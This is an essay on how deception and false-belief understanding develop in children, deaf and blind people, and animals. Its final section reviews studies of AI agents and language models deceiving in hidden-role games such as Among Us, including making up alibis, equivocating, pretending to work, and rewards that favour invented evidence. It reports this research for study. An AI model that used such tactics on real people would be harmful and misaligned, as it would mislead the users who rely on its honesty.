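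Children may learn more about false beliefs from what people say to them than from handling things. *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003) compared several ways of training three-year-olds to understand false beliefs. Children who only encountered deceptive objects, which look like one thing and turn out to be another, didn't improve. Children did improve if an adult talked with them about how the objects looked and what they really were, even without words such as "think" or "believe". Others improved after practising sentences that contain another sentence, such as "Anna said that the key was in the box", without seeing any deceptive objects.

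This is a problem for the idea that checking the world is enough to teach children about false belief, since the objects alone gave them plenty of surprises. The result fits Davidson's view better, because talking about the objects made them compare two ways of seeing the same thing. But the sentence training suggests that children can also learn about belief from the structure of language, without a surprising object. "Anna said that the key was in the box" can be true when there is no key in the box, so a child who understands the sentence must keep what Anna said apart from where the key is.

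### What comes first

If children had to understand false beliefs before they could deceive, few should win the cup game before passing a false-belief test. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of 46 months. Six children dropped out during the study.

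| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of lies in ten rounds | 4.55 | 6.21 | 8.43 |
| Understood that others may want different things | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Understood that others may believe different things | 79% | 94% | 92% |
| Understood that others may not know what the child knows | 33% | 60% | 89% |
| Passed the false-belief task | 10% | 30% | 51% |
| Understood how a mistaken person will feel | 34% | 51% | 65% |

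At the first test, only about one child in ten passed the false-belief task. Even if these children had lied in every round, the others must still have lied in about four rounds out of ten on average. The scores were so spread out that many children must have lied almost every time and many others almost never. A good number of children therefore won regularly by misleading the adult before they could pass the task. They may have understood more than they could show in answering its verbal questions, but they could apparently deceive without being able to answer them.

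Zhao and colleagues then looked at which abilities predicted later lying, controlling for the children's age, vocabulary and how much they already lied. Children who understood at the first test that other people may want different things lied more at the second, but only about nine children failed the question about desires, so this result depends on very few of them. Children who understood that other people may not know what they themselves know lied more at the third test, as did children with more self-control, but both results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Passing the false-belief task did not predict later lying. A child who sees that the adult also wants the sticker has a reason to mislead her, and has an opportunity if he also sees that she doesn't know where it is.

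The study also doesn't support the idea that children learn about other minds by deceiving people. Children who lied more at the second test made less progress by the third in understanding how a mistaken person feels. Zhao and colleagues didn't expect this, and suggest that children who lied less may have worried more about the adult's disappointment. They want to see whether the finding can be repeated before drawing conclusions from it.

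Children with a better theory of mind lie more, but Gao and colleagues note that two reviews that pooled many studies found only small effects. A child can probably start misleading people before she fully understands false beliefs, since it may be enough to know what they want and what they haven't seen. Lessons about belief make her more likely to deceive, and the four-day experiment suggests that lessons in deception also help her understand belief. There is little evidence that practicing deception without lessons does the same.

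### Deception before the age of three

The hiding games may miss children's earliest deceptions because they require a child to understand rules and hold back an answer. *The Early Deception Survey (EDS)* (Hoicka, Prouten and colleagues, 2026) instead uses parents' reports of what happens at home. At first, 130 parents reported 16 types of deception in children under 47 months, the earliest at eight months. The researchers then tested a 16-question survey on samples of 167 and 382. They estimated that a quarter of children deceive in at least one of these ways by 10 months, half by 16 months, three quarters by two years and nearly all by 38 months.

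University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* describes two-year-olds who pretend not to hear that it is time to tidy up, or shake their heads when asked whether they have eaten chocolate. Three-year-olds may say that a ghost ate it. They may also complain that a sibling hit them without mentioning that they hit first. This complaint is true but misleading, like Mary's answer about Valentino.

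In the same survey, parents who said they deceived their children more tended to report that the children understood more deception. The minority of parents who encouraged deception reported that their children both understood and produced more of it. Being deceived may teach a child how deception works, but each parent answered the questions about both herself and her child, so a parent who tends to notice trickery may report more of it in both.

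Other results give reason for caution about parents' reports. In a sample of 85 children, survey scores were unrelated to performance on laboratory deception tasks. Parents' reports agreed strongly with each other in a sample of 28, but poorly with those of nursery staff in a sample of ten. A survey also can't show what a child intended. Kang Lee, a psychologist who studies children's lies, says he first caught his son lying when the boy was 14 months old. His son made the sign for milk when he wasn't hungry, and laughed when his parents ran to the fridge. He may have meant to deceive them, but he may also have been joking, or have learned that the sign made his parents run.

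The same doubt applies to older toddlers. *Predicting Deception in Preschoolers* recounts how Charles Darwin's son, at 32 months, took pickle juice from the kitchen against instructions, rolled up his pinafore to cover the stains and denied everything. Darwin thought this was intentional deceit. The boy was hiding something, but he could have done it because stains and confessions had got him into trouble before.

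Psychologists often study such denials by leaving a child alone with something she has been told not to look at, then asking whether she looked. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* questions whether children this young deny peeking in order to create a false belief, since most children under four fail the standard test of understanding one. The method also tests lying only in children who peek, because the others have nothing to lie about. It may therefore miss some children with enough self-control to lie well, because they also have enough not to peek.

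In the 1980s, researchers already disagreed about whether children under four can think about false beliefs. Chandler and colleagues (1989), in *Small-scale deceit*, watched 50 children between two and a half and five play a hide-and-seek board game in which they could use deceptive tricks. The researchers presented the results as evidence that children under about four do have this ability. But a child can use a trick without thinking about what her opponent will believe. The evidence would be stronger if she misled an opponent but gave honest clues to a partner, since a child who simply enjoyed making false clues would use them with both.

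Some psychologists think even infants understand deceptive intentions. In *Infants understand deceptive intentions to implant false beliefs about identity*, Scott, Richman and Baillargeon (2015) showed 17-month-olds a scene in which a thief steals a rattling toy while its owner is away and leaves a silent toy in its place. They measured how long the infants looked at different versions of the scene, and concluded that the infants expected the trick to work only if the two toys looked the same. If this is right, children have some idea of how a false belief arises well before they tell their first lies.

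The conclusion is uncertain, however, because infants may look longer at a scene for reasons unrelated to belief, and because several laboratories have failed to replicate other well-known findings on false-belief understanding in infants. Heinrich and Liszkowski also discuss studies that don't depend on looking times. Infants in these studies intervened when an adult needed help finding an object, and did so less if she already knew where it was or didn't want to fetch it. These infants were keeping track of what the adult knew and wanted, but they may still have had no idea that she could believe something false.

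### Lies that people excuse

Children who can deceive still have to learn when other people will object. They also have to learn that a lie people excuse is still a lie. Someone who says she loves a bar of soap she doesn't want has lied, though few people would blame her.

Parents often tell children that honesty is important, but Setoh et al. (2019), in *Parenting by lying*, point out that parents around the world also lie to their children to make them obey. In research mentioned by Quartz, children whose parents had taught them that lying is sometimes acceptable told more lies to protect themselves than children whose parents had taught them that it never is. Those parents may have been thinking of kind lies, but their children applied the exception to self-protective lies too.

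Researchers study polite lies by giving a child a disappointing present and asking whether she likes it. According to Gao and colleagues, children as young as three have said yes to spare the giver's feelings. School-age children are better at keeping up the pretence, for instance by saying they like how soft the present is. Younger children tend to disapprove of lies told to help somebody, while older ones view them more favourably and explain that they wanted to be polite or avoid hurting anyone. This shift happens at roughly the ages when children in the comic-strip study gave more weight to what a speaker intended, so the two changes may be connected.

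Gao and colleagues tested whether thinking about other people's minds leads children to tell such lies. They recruited 115 nine- and ten-year-olds in China and excluded 35 who already lied about the disappointing present. Of the remaining children, 66 completed the study. Children who hadn't lied were presumably able to at that age, so most of them either chose to be honest or saw no reason to lie. Over four weekly lessons, one group read and discussed stories about a misunderstanding, an attempt to persuade, a double bluff and a joke, wrote their own stories, and practised words for mental states. The control group discussed stories about physical events.

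Two weeks after the lessons, the first group was more likely to say something kind about the present, even though the researchers had deliberately left out a story about white lies. The children had apparently applied what they learned about one kind of situation to another. This suggests that children can learn something about lying from stories, as the text view holds, but these children also had a teacher who asked questions and responded to their answers. The effect was gone six months later.

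PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* describes an experiment in which children who had permission to deceive an adult did so less often. They may have taken the permission as a reminder that lying is usually wrong. But in a game against an opponent, they may also have inferred that the adult expected a lie, so telling the truth would be more likely to fool the adult.

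Children's honesty may also depend on whom they are playing with. The Hai||om children who mistrusted competing peers but did not deceive them knew those peers well. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* suggests that concern for their reputation may have influenced them, as it does Western children from about the age of five. If so, they may have understood how to deceive a friend but thought it unwise.

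The rules about honesty also have to fit with other rules, such as the expectation that people be modest about their achievements. Ma et al. (2026), in *When honesty meets modesty*, found that children and adults consistently preferred a truth-teller to someone whose lie broke the local rules of modesty. Because a boastful lie breaks both rules, disapproval of it doesn't show which rule people care about more. A modest lie, as when a child denies having done a good deed, can help show this because it breaks the rule about honesty while following the one about modesty.

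A child who learned about lying only from being scolded would be confused, because she gets into trouble both for falsely denying that she ate the chocolate and for telling her grandmother that the soap is a horrible present. To predict both reactions, she has to consider why the other person wants to know and how the answer will affect them.

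## What animals, deaf children and blind people show about bodies, senses and conversation

Most children have a body, working senses and people who talk to them while they learn to deceive, so studies of ordinary development can't show which of these matters most. Comparisons with animals, deaf children and blind children can help separate them. Animals share a world with one another but have no language. Many deaf children see what people around them do but miss years of conversation, while blind children take part in conversation but can't see.

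### Animals that mislead each other

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten watched a young baboon, Paul, come across an adult, Mel, who had dug up an edible bulb. Paul looked around and screamed, as young baboons do when they are attacked. His mother, who ranked above Mel, ran up and chased Mel away, and Paul ate the bulb. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) call this tactical deception, in which an animal uses an "honest" act from its normal repertoire in a different context to mislead animals it knows. This definition is stricter than the functional one. It excludes a harmless snake with the coloured rings of a venomous species, because the snake can't choose when to show them.

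Published records of deception in primates were few and often anecdotal, so Whiten and Byrne collected more from other primatologists. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, Byrne and Whiten (1992) allowed for how much researchers had studied each group and found unusually many cases among baboons and chimpanzees, and none among lemurs and their close relatives. They reported that the records suggesting an animal took account of another's intentions came from great apes, while working out what another can see seemed more widespread.

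However, a collection of anecdotes can mislead. Young baboons scream often, and an observer is more likely to write down a scream that gets the baboon food. Observers may also describe more than they see. One observer described female monkeys "pretending" to be interested in grooming a mother to get near her infant. A critic pointed out that the observer had only seen a female groom a mother and then touch the infant.

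Even a reliable record does not show what the deceiver was thinking. In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, Bennett (1988) explains why deception had looked like a promising way to find out whether animals think about thoughts. A deceiver seems to want another animal to be mistaken, and so must have some idea of that animal's state of mind. But what Paul gains depends on what his mother does, so he needs to expect only that she will come when he screams, much as the child with the sweet may have learned only that saying "left" works.

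### Hiding food from a rival

Experiments can at least rule out coincidence. In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues put a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. The low-ranking chimpanzee could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from its rival. Although it would normally lose a contest over food, it preferred the hidden piece. It had a short head start, so it couldn't wait to see where its rival went. With a transparent barrier, the preference disappeared. Another laboratory failed to repeat the result, but members of the original group obtained it again in 2007.

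Food-storing birds also seem to take account of who is watching. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that scrub jays that had hidden food in front of another jay later moved much of it to new places when they were alone. They did so less if they had hidden it in private, and only jays that had themselves stolen food from other birds did this. Moving the food puts the watching bird in the same position as Maxi, whose chocolate has gone from the cupboard where he left it. But the jay may not think of the watcher as mistaken. A computer model in which being watched made a bird stressed, and stress made it move food, reproduced much of the pattern. A later experiment with real jays found no sign that stress explained it.

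A chimpanzee that takes the hidden food might be thinking about what its rival believes, or only about what the rival can see. It might also have learned that rivals tend to go for food they have been facing. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk defend the last kind of explanation in *Chimpanzee minds*. On their "reinterpretation hypothesis", humans and chimpanzees inherited the same ability to generalise about behaviour, and humans later added a way of describing that behaviour in terms of mental states. Chimpanzees would then do many of the same things as humans without thinking about minds. If so, further clever behaviour from a chimpanzee is weak evidence that it thinks about minds.

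A better experiment gives the animal a new experience and tests whether it applies this to others. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner did this with ravens in 2016. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, they hid food in that room while a loudspeaker behind the wall played the sounds of another raven. When the peephole was open, but not when it was closed, they behaved as they do when a rival is watching. No other raven was present, so they could not have been reacting to another bird's gaze or movements. This is good evidence that ravens can work out what another could see, but it doesn't show that they can work out what another believes.

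The evidence that animals understand false belief is weaker. In 2008, Juliane Kaminski, Call and Michael Tomasello reported that chimpanzees in a competitive game distinguished a rival that knew where food was from one that didn't know, but not from one that was mistaken. Six-year-old children did distinguish the mistaken rival from the one that knew. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues found that apes watching films looked first towards the place where a mistaken person would search. In a 2019 follow-up, apes anticipated the mistake of a person standing behind a screen if they knew from experience that the screen was opaque, but not if they knew that an identical-looking screen was see-through. This is harder to explain by learned cues, because both groups watched the same films. But the apes only had to look, and did not have to use the mistake for their own purposes.

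The barrier experiment also doesn't involve deception in the strict sense. A chimpanzee that eats food its rival can't see leaves the rival ignorant but not mistaken, like a child who quietly takes a biscuit.

### Deaf children and the talk around them

About 90 to 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and few of these parents become fluent in one. Their children can see people hide things, search for them and look surprised, but they miss much of the talk that would explain what they see. A hearing child can learn even from an ordinary question, such as "Where are my keys?", that the speaker wants her keys and doesn't know where they are. Words for mental states make up about five per cent of what hearing toddlers hear in conversation, but adults hardly ever use them with deaf toddlers.

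In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of the false-belief task to 26 deaf children in Australia, whose average age was ten and a half. Only 35 per cent passed both, according to *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025). But the two children whose parents were deaf and signed did well, which suggested that deafness itself didn't cause the low pass rate.

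Peterson and Siegal then compared larger groups on three tasks. Deaf children who had learned to sign late passed an average of 1.44 tasks, even though they were about nine years old. Deaf children who had grown up with a signer at home passed 2.73, and hearing four-year-olds passed 2.52. Teachers rated the two deaf groups' language skills about equally, so the late signers' current ability to communicate doesn't easily explain the gap. Over the next few years, other researchers found the same pattern. In *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism*, Peterson and Siegal combined 11 studies and attributed the delay mainly to a lack of early conversation about what people think, though they also considered neurological explanations.

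A child might understand false belief but fail a test of it because they can't follow the story or the question. To address this, Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight in a 2007 study, using some tests that needed very few words. Children with deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age, but children with hearing parents did worse, even on the tests with few words. Children with larger vocabularies did better on both kinds of test, as did children who understood sentences like "Anna said that the key was in the box". *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* concludes from such results that children need language to develop reasoning about false beliefs, and not only to understand the test.

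Tests that record where a child looks need even less language. In one that Meristo and Surian review, nine deaf children with signing parents looked in advance to where a mistaken character would search, as hearing children did. Thirteen deaf children from hearing families looked there no more often than chance. A difference also appeared in ten deaf toddlers of around two, but only when the character had a false belief, so the toddlers weren't just having trouble following the film. These samples are very small, and the doubts about looking experiments with infants apply here too. If the results hold up, conversation starts to matter for understanding beliefs long before a child can answer questions about them.

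Early language may also not be enough if children later find conversation hard to follow. In a study in Estonia and Sweden, deaf children who had signed from birth scored 82 per cent on a set of tests if their schools taught in both a sign language and a spoken one. Those whose schools taught through speech and lip-reading scored 56 per cent, about the same as children who had learned to sign late. The schools may have differed in other ways, but both groups who had signed from birth had signing parents, so their early years can't easily explain the gap between them.

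Most of these children improve with time. In *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, Russell, Hosie and colleagues tested deaf children between 4 and 16 and found that significantly more 13- to 16-year-olds passed than younger ones. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, may prevent much of the delay if children receive them early enough. In one study, 25 children who had started using an implant at about one year old averaged 3.80 on six theory-of-mind tasks, compared with 3.96 for hearing children. Studies of children who received implants later mostly found larger gaps.

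### Mouldy bread and two bears

In *The Understanding of Communicative Intentions in Children with Severe-to-Profound Hearing Loss*, Kelly, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tested whether deaf children could tell a lie from a mistake. An experimenter showed each child a piece of mouldy bread and covered the mould with jam. Tom, a toy bear, watched, while another bear, Ben, had his back turned and wore headphones. A hungry third bear then asked whether the bread was all right to eat, and both Tom and Ben said it was. The child had to say whether each bear had lied or made a mistake.

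Both bears made the same false statement, so the child had to judge them by what each had seen. Children could earn four points: one for each bear, one for saying Tom was the naughty one, and one for explaining why. The 26 deaf children with hearing parents, whose average age was nine and a half, scored an average of 2.15. Hearing children of the same age all scored 4.

Kelly and colleagues included only children who had correctly answered whether each bear knew about the mould, and almost all the deaf children had. So these children knew that Tom knew, but many didn't conclude that he had lied. They may not have known the words "lie" and "mistake" well enough. Kelly and colleagues tried to deal with this by also asking which bear was naughty, since parents use "naughty" much more often, but the deaf children found that question difficult too. When Kelly and colleagues compared the deaf children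 with hearing children who had the same vocabulary but were about four years younger, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Ten deaf children with signing parents did exactly as well as hearing children of the same age. But most of them were over seven, an age at which hearing children get everything right, so a small delay at five or six wouldn't have shown up.

Deaf children seem to have less trouble deceiving people. In another study, 45 deaf children aged four and a half to eight who were learning to speak played deception games as well as 45 somewhat younger hearing children, but did much worse on false-belief tests, even tests that used few words. The Chinese children who won the cup game before they could pass a false-belief test showed the same pattern, and parents report trickery in babies who can't yet talk. Conversation therefore seems to matter less for misleading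 somebody than for recognising what a liar has done.

### Signers in Nicaragua

Deaf children in rich countries usually get some language lessons, so they can't show what happens to people who get none. Nicaragua had no established sign language until deaf children began to meet at a new school in Managua in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The first pupils built a simple shared language from the gestures they used at home. Younger children learned it from them and made it richer.

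Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested signers of this new language over two years. In the test, as Scientific American describes it, pictures show a boy leaving the room and another boy moving a toy from under the bed. Participants choose between an ending in which the first boy returns and looks under the bed and one in which he goes to the new place. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", and did not show an understanding of false belief. But signers whose language developed during the two years also improved at the test.

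These adults had lived among other people for decades and had talked with one another since childhood. They must have encountered many mistakes, and probably many tricks. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* therefore concludes that language learning contributes something that social experience alone does not. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* cautions that nobody had tested these adults by recording where they looked, so they may have had some understanding that the pictures didn't reveal.

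Some deaf Nicaraguans never joined the signing community and communicate with their hearing families through homesign, gestures of their own that nobody around them uses as a main language. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four such adults, aged 26 to 35. All four could identify which of two pictures the experimenter saw from across the table, and as a group they did as well as the comparison groups at working out how an object looked to her. They also passed a test with an instant camera. The experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, then replaced the duck with a truck while the picture developed face down. The adults correctly expected the photograph to show the duck, so they could distinguish how things had been from how they were now.

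The false-belief tests needed almost no language. Participants chose the best of three plates of biscuits, then discovered that the four biscuits on the fullest plate were ceramic. They also found a key in a matchbox. Then someone who had seen none of this came in, and the participants could earn money by predicting what that person would choose. None of the four homesigners predicted that the newcomer would pick the plate of ceramic biscuits or use the matchbox to light something. They expected the newcomer to choose as if he knew what they knew, although the same tricks had just fooled them.

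The comparison groups make this striking failure harder to interpret. Of eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish all their lives but had hardly been to school, only four passed the biscuit test and three the matchbox test. If each homesigner had the same chance of passing as these adults, all four would fail the first test about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴) and the second about 15 per cent (0.625⁴). Lack of schooling may explain part of the result. Deaf people also often find that hearing people know things they don't, so the homesigners may have assumed that the hearing newcomer knew about the tricks. Of six signers from the first group in Managua, three passed the biscuit test and one the matchbox test. Five of these six had taken the same tests ten years earlier and had not improved, which limits how much one can expect from the progress that Pyers and Senghas found.

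A study from Bluefields, another Nicaraguan town, suggests how these difficulties may affect the understanding of deception. In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl tested 22 deaf people who had started learning to sign between the ages of 5 and 33. Ten of the 11 who had started by the age of ten passed a false-belief test with pictures, compared with four of the 11 who had started later. Participants also retold a short silent cartoon in which a character called Mr Koumal finds some banknotes and argues with himself about whether to keep them, until a beggar takes them without his noticing.

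Of the eight people who had failed the false-belief test, only two described the beggar's deception. Five of them mentioned six or seven of the eight mental states that fluent signers included, such as doubt and desire, so the group hadn't simply said less about minds in general. They most often left out deception and the ignorance of the woman who had dropped the money. They could follow a character who wanted something or couldn't decide, perhaps because his face and movements showed it. Deception is harder to see because it depends on a person looking honest.

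People who learn sign language late can still develop this understanding. One participant in the study first encountered sign language at 29, and six years later passed the false-belief test and described all eight mental states. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but it is evidence against a strict age limit.

### Blind children and what others see

Blind children, by contrast, can join in conversation from the start, but they can't see where people look, what they point at or how their faces change. If children learned what a false belief is mainly by watching people search in the wrong place, blindness should seriously hinder that learning.

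Early studies reported delays of four years or more in blind children on false-belief tests. Michael Brambring and Doreen Asbrock suspected that many of these tests relied on visual experience, and in 2010 they published results from versions that used touch and sound instead. Blind children reached the pass mark at an average of six years and eight months, and sighted children at five years and one month. This 19-month gap is about the size of the delays that blind children show in some other areas, and it closes as they grow up. Not seeing other people's faces may contribute to it, since parents and young children often use shared looks to settle what they are talking about.

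Adults who have been blind from birth understand sight in some detail. In 2009, Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe had blind and sighted adults listen to stories about people who learned something by seeing or hearing it. Both groups used the same brain regions to think about the characters' minds. That alone doesn't show that they reasoned alike. In 2014, Jorie Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe found that, in both blind and sighted people, activity in one of these regions differed depending on whether a character had seen or heard something. Bedny and colleagues later asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar verbs such as "peek", "glance" and "stare" are, and the two groups gave much the same answers.

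The difference between peeking and staring matters for deception because someone who peeks usually doesn't want to be noticed. A blind person who has never seen a card can understand what a cheat is doing when he peeks at another player's cards. She probably learned much of this from what people say, as the text view predicts. But she can also build on her own perceptions. She knows that a closed door muffles a voice and that she can listen without anyone realising, so she can think of sight as another way of finding things out, with its own range and obstacles.

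### Comparing the groups

| Group | Sight | Early conversation | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, jays and ravens | Yes | None | Keep food from rivals and take account of what others can see; understanding of false belief disputed |
| Deaf adults with only homesign | Yes | Gestures, but no shared language | Work out what others see; none of four passed a false-belief test |
| Deaf children of hearing parents | Yes | Often little | Do well at deception games; late to understand false belief and to tell lies from mistakes |
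| Deaf children of signing parents | Yes | Yes, in sign | Understand false belief, and tell lies from mistakes, about as early as hearing children |
| Blind children | No | Yes | Somewhat late to understand false belief, then catch up; as adults, reason well about sight |

The comparison suggests that conversation matters more than sight for understanding false belief, and that watching people is a poor substitute for talking with them. Deaf children with signing parents have little or no delay, although they hear no more than other deaf children. The homesigners had seen people act on mistakes all their lives but still expected a newcomer to know about the ceramic biscuits.

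Like the training study with deceptive objects, this counts against the idea that checking the world is enough, and fits Davidson's view better. But the results don't show which part of conversation matters. Conversation provides words and sentence patterns for describing beliefs, which could also come from a book, and partners who answer, disagree and correct misunderstandings. The first signers in Managua had plenty of partners but few words for thinking and knowing, and they did badly. The Estonian children who had signed from birth presumably had such words, but those in schools where they couldn't easily follow what people said also did badly. So both may be necessary, though it would take much larger studies to be sure.

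The comparison also cannot show whether a learner could do without a body, because everybody in the table has one. They all move around, want things, and live among others who may help or cheat them. A blind woman who learns about peeking from conversation has already listened at doors and hidden things in her pockets. Her success shows that words can make up for a missing sense, but not that they could make up for all the senses at once.

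## What artificial agents learn from games that reward deception

Researchers can choose what an artificial agent perceives, what earns it a reward and what text it was trained on beforehand, so they can separate influences that nearly always come together in a child. They often use hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. An agent may do well in such a game because it has a concept of false belief that it could also use elsewhere, or because it has learned a tactic that works only in that game.

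Language models complicate this test because they are trained on text about deception before they play. People have written strategy guides, game reports and arguments about Werewolf and Among Us, two popular games that reward deception. If a model playing the traitor invents an alibi, it may have learned how from text, and the game may have supplied only the incentive. To find out what agents learn from interaction alone, researchers need agents that start without any language.

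Researchers can't use leading models to isolate the effect of training on text either, because developers also train them with rewards in interactive environments. But researchers can give some copies of a model extra practice with other agents and compare them with copies that didn't get it.

### Soldiers who hide which side they are on

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents without using any text. In the game, six soldiers move around a map. Four are on the blue side. They know where to find a general and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. A red soldier tries to find the general and shoot him. A green soldier earns points by cutting down trees and has no interest in the general. Only the red soldier can see which side the others are on. The soldiers can't talk, so they can reveal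 or hide their side only by how they move and shoot.

In half of the training runs, the red soldier also received a bonus for misleading the others about its side. The bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = π(*a* | true side) / Σ π(*a* | *z*) · P(*z*)

Here π(*a* | *z*) is the probability that a soldier on side *z* would take action *a* in this situation, and P(*z*) is the probability that an observer gives to that side before seeing the action. The sum covers all three sides. If the observer updates by Bayes' rule, the action multiplies the probability of the soldier's true side by ρ.

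Suppose a blue soldier thinks a stranger is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The stranger, who is in fact red, walks towards the trees. A green soldier would do this with probability 0.6, and a red or blue one with probability 0.1. Weighted by the blue soldier's beliefs, the overall probability of the move is 0.2, so ρ is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The blue soldier's estimate that the stranger is red falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the stranger earns a bonus of about 0.69. The stranger would lose points for an action that made its side more obvious.

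When red received the bonus, blue soldiers gave an average probability of 0.62 to the players' true sides, compared with 0.71 without it. The margins of error were 0.08 and 0.07, so the ranges overlap. Red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2 with the bonus, but a defeat scores −10, so red was still losing most games.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its side, although doing so would clearly have helped it. The green soldier became more misleading without being rewarded for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass itself off as green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from shooting it. As with the evolved robots, whether misleading behaviour appeared depended on the reward it brought and how easily an agent could discover it by chance.

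The bonus makes the experiment a weaker test of whether interaction supplies the idea of false belief, because the researchers put that idea into the reward. A separate part of each agent predicted what the others would think of its actions. The researchers used these predictions to calculate the bonus and removed that part after training. The remaining network turns what the soldier sees into movements and shots. It may keep track of what blue soldiers take it for, or it may have learned habits such as staying near the trees when others are watching.

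Aitchison and colleagues also built a voting system that let players remove a suspect, but the agents never learned to use it effectively. The researchers left it out of the main experiment, so soldiers could shoot a player they suspected but had no shared way to accuse or judge that player.

### An arms race in guessing what others think

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AVCORP* how deception could encourage agents to model other minds more deeply. A deceiver has to consider what her target believes. A target who wants to catch her must also consider what she wants him to believe, and she can then do better by anticipating his suspicion. Saad and colleagues cite Ştefan Sarkadi, who argued in a 2023 paper that deception drives such an arms race in societies of artificial agents.

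Reasoning about what others believe seems to help only up to a point. Aitchison and colleagues cite simulations in which agents did better if they considered what others believed and what others believed about them, but gained little from going further. Their own soldiers therefore stop at the second of these levels.

Such simulations can explain why an ability to model minds would spread once some agents had it, but they explain less about where that ability comes from. If a programmer supplies agents that reason at different depths and lets them compete, the result shows which depth does best, but the programmer has already provided the idea of belief.

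### Rewarding speakers for what listeners conclude

Agents playing Among Us have more to talk about than the soldiers had. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks around a map. A few are impostors, who kill crewmates and try not to be caught. When somebody reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote on whether to eject a player.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained models to play crewmates in a simplified version of the game. To practise listening, a model predicts who the impostor is from what it has seen and what others have said. To practise speaking, it receives a reward based on how each message changes the other living crewmates' beliefs about the true impostor. If Red is the impostor, a message that raises a listener's probability for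 Red from 0.25 to 0.6 increases the speaker's reward.

This trains the model on how its messages affect listeners, which text prediction does not do. But the reward does not depend on whether the speaker believed its message. A crewmate who falsely claims to have seen Red over the body earns the same reward as one who really saw it, as long as listeners believe both equally. Inventing evidence is risky when the crewmate is unsure about Red, because accusing an innocent player may draw suspicion away from the real impostor. Once the crewmate is fairly confident that Red is the impostor, lying could become the best move. The reward therefore encourages speakers to lead others to the right suspect, but not necessarily to be honest.

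### Vague answers in a thousand games

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) recorded 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Every player was a copy of the language model Llama 3.2. The instructions gave each player its role, objectives and the rules, and left it to decide what to say.

Another language model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements by type and classed 91.2 per cent as equivocation, meaning vague language that misleads without being plainly false. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2 per cent, and 0.7 per cent concealed something. The rest were unclear or incomplete. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training teaches models to avoid obvious falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague.

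However, equivocation is difficult to recognise from wording alone. One of the paper's examples is a player who says he was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened. This is misleading if he is an impostor who has just killed somebody there, but true if he is a crewmate who saw nothing. The analysis of deception covers both roles, so the 91.2 per cent may include honest players who were unsure.

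The types of deception also didn't reliably predict who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But such games usually have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. The results support only the conclusion that this model seldom told plain lies, even in a game that gave it a reason to.

### Impostors with bodies in Minecraft

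Players in such games deceive each other through actions as well as talk. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, where models that process images and text move through a three-dimensional space. Two impostors play against six crewmates. The researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive act in 48 recorded games. Eleven are non-verbal, such as pretending to work on a task or walking past a body without reporting it, and twelve are verbal, such as making up an alibi or accusing the accuser.

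They then ran 192 matches with two models, varying how the impostors remembered events, planned, reflected on past meetings and received instructions. The acts most closely associated with winning were non-verbal. The correlation with winning was 0.43 for killing only when no witness was near and 0.41 for fleeing afterwards, compared with 0.16 for accusing someone else and almost zero for giving a false alibi.

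These correlations overstate how much winning depended on deception. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates, and each careful killing also counts as a deceptive act. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these acts may simply be good play.

Pretending to work is a better example of deception because it has little purpose unless somebody is watching. In a second experiment with 12 models, the three most successful impostors pretended to work about 12.6 times a game, and the three least successful 1.9 times. But this comparison covers only six models, and in the first experiment pretending to work had almost no correlation with winning.

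The crewmates won 105 of the 192 matches, but they voted out both impostors in only seven of those wins. In the other 98, they won by finishing their tasks. A model's win rate as a crewmate is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises lies.

Ten preliminary games showed how much the impostors depended on being told where everyone was. Normally, each model received images and a text description of the whole map, including where it had last seen the other players. When Ahn and colleagues gave the impostors only a first-person view, the impostors killed no one. One model won none of its five games, and the other won once, because time ran out.

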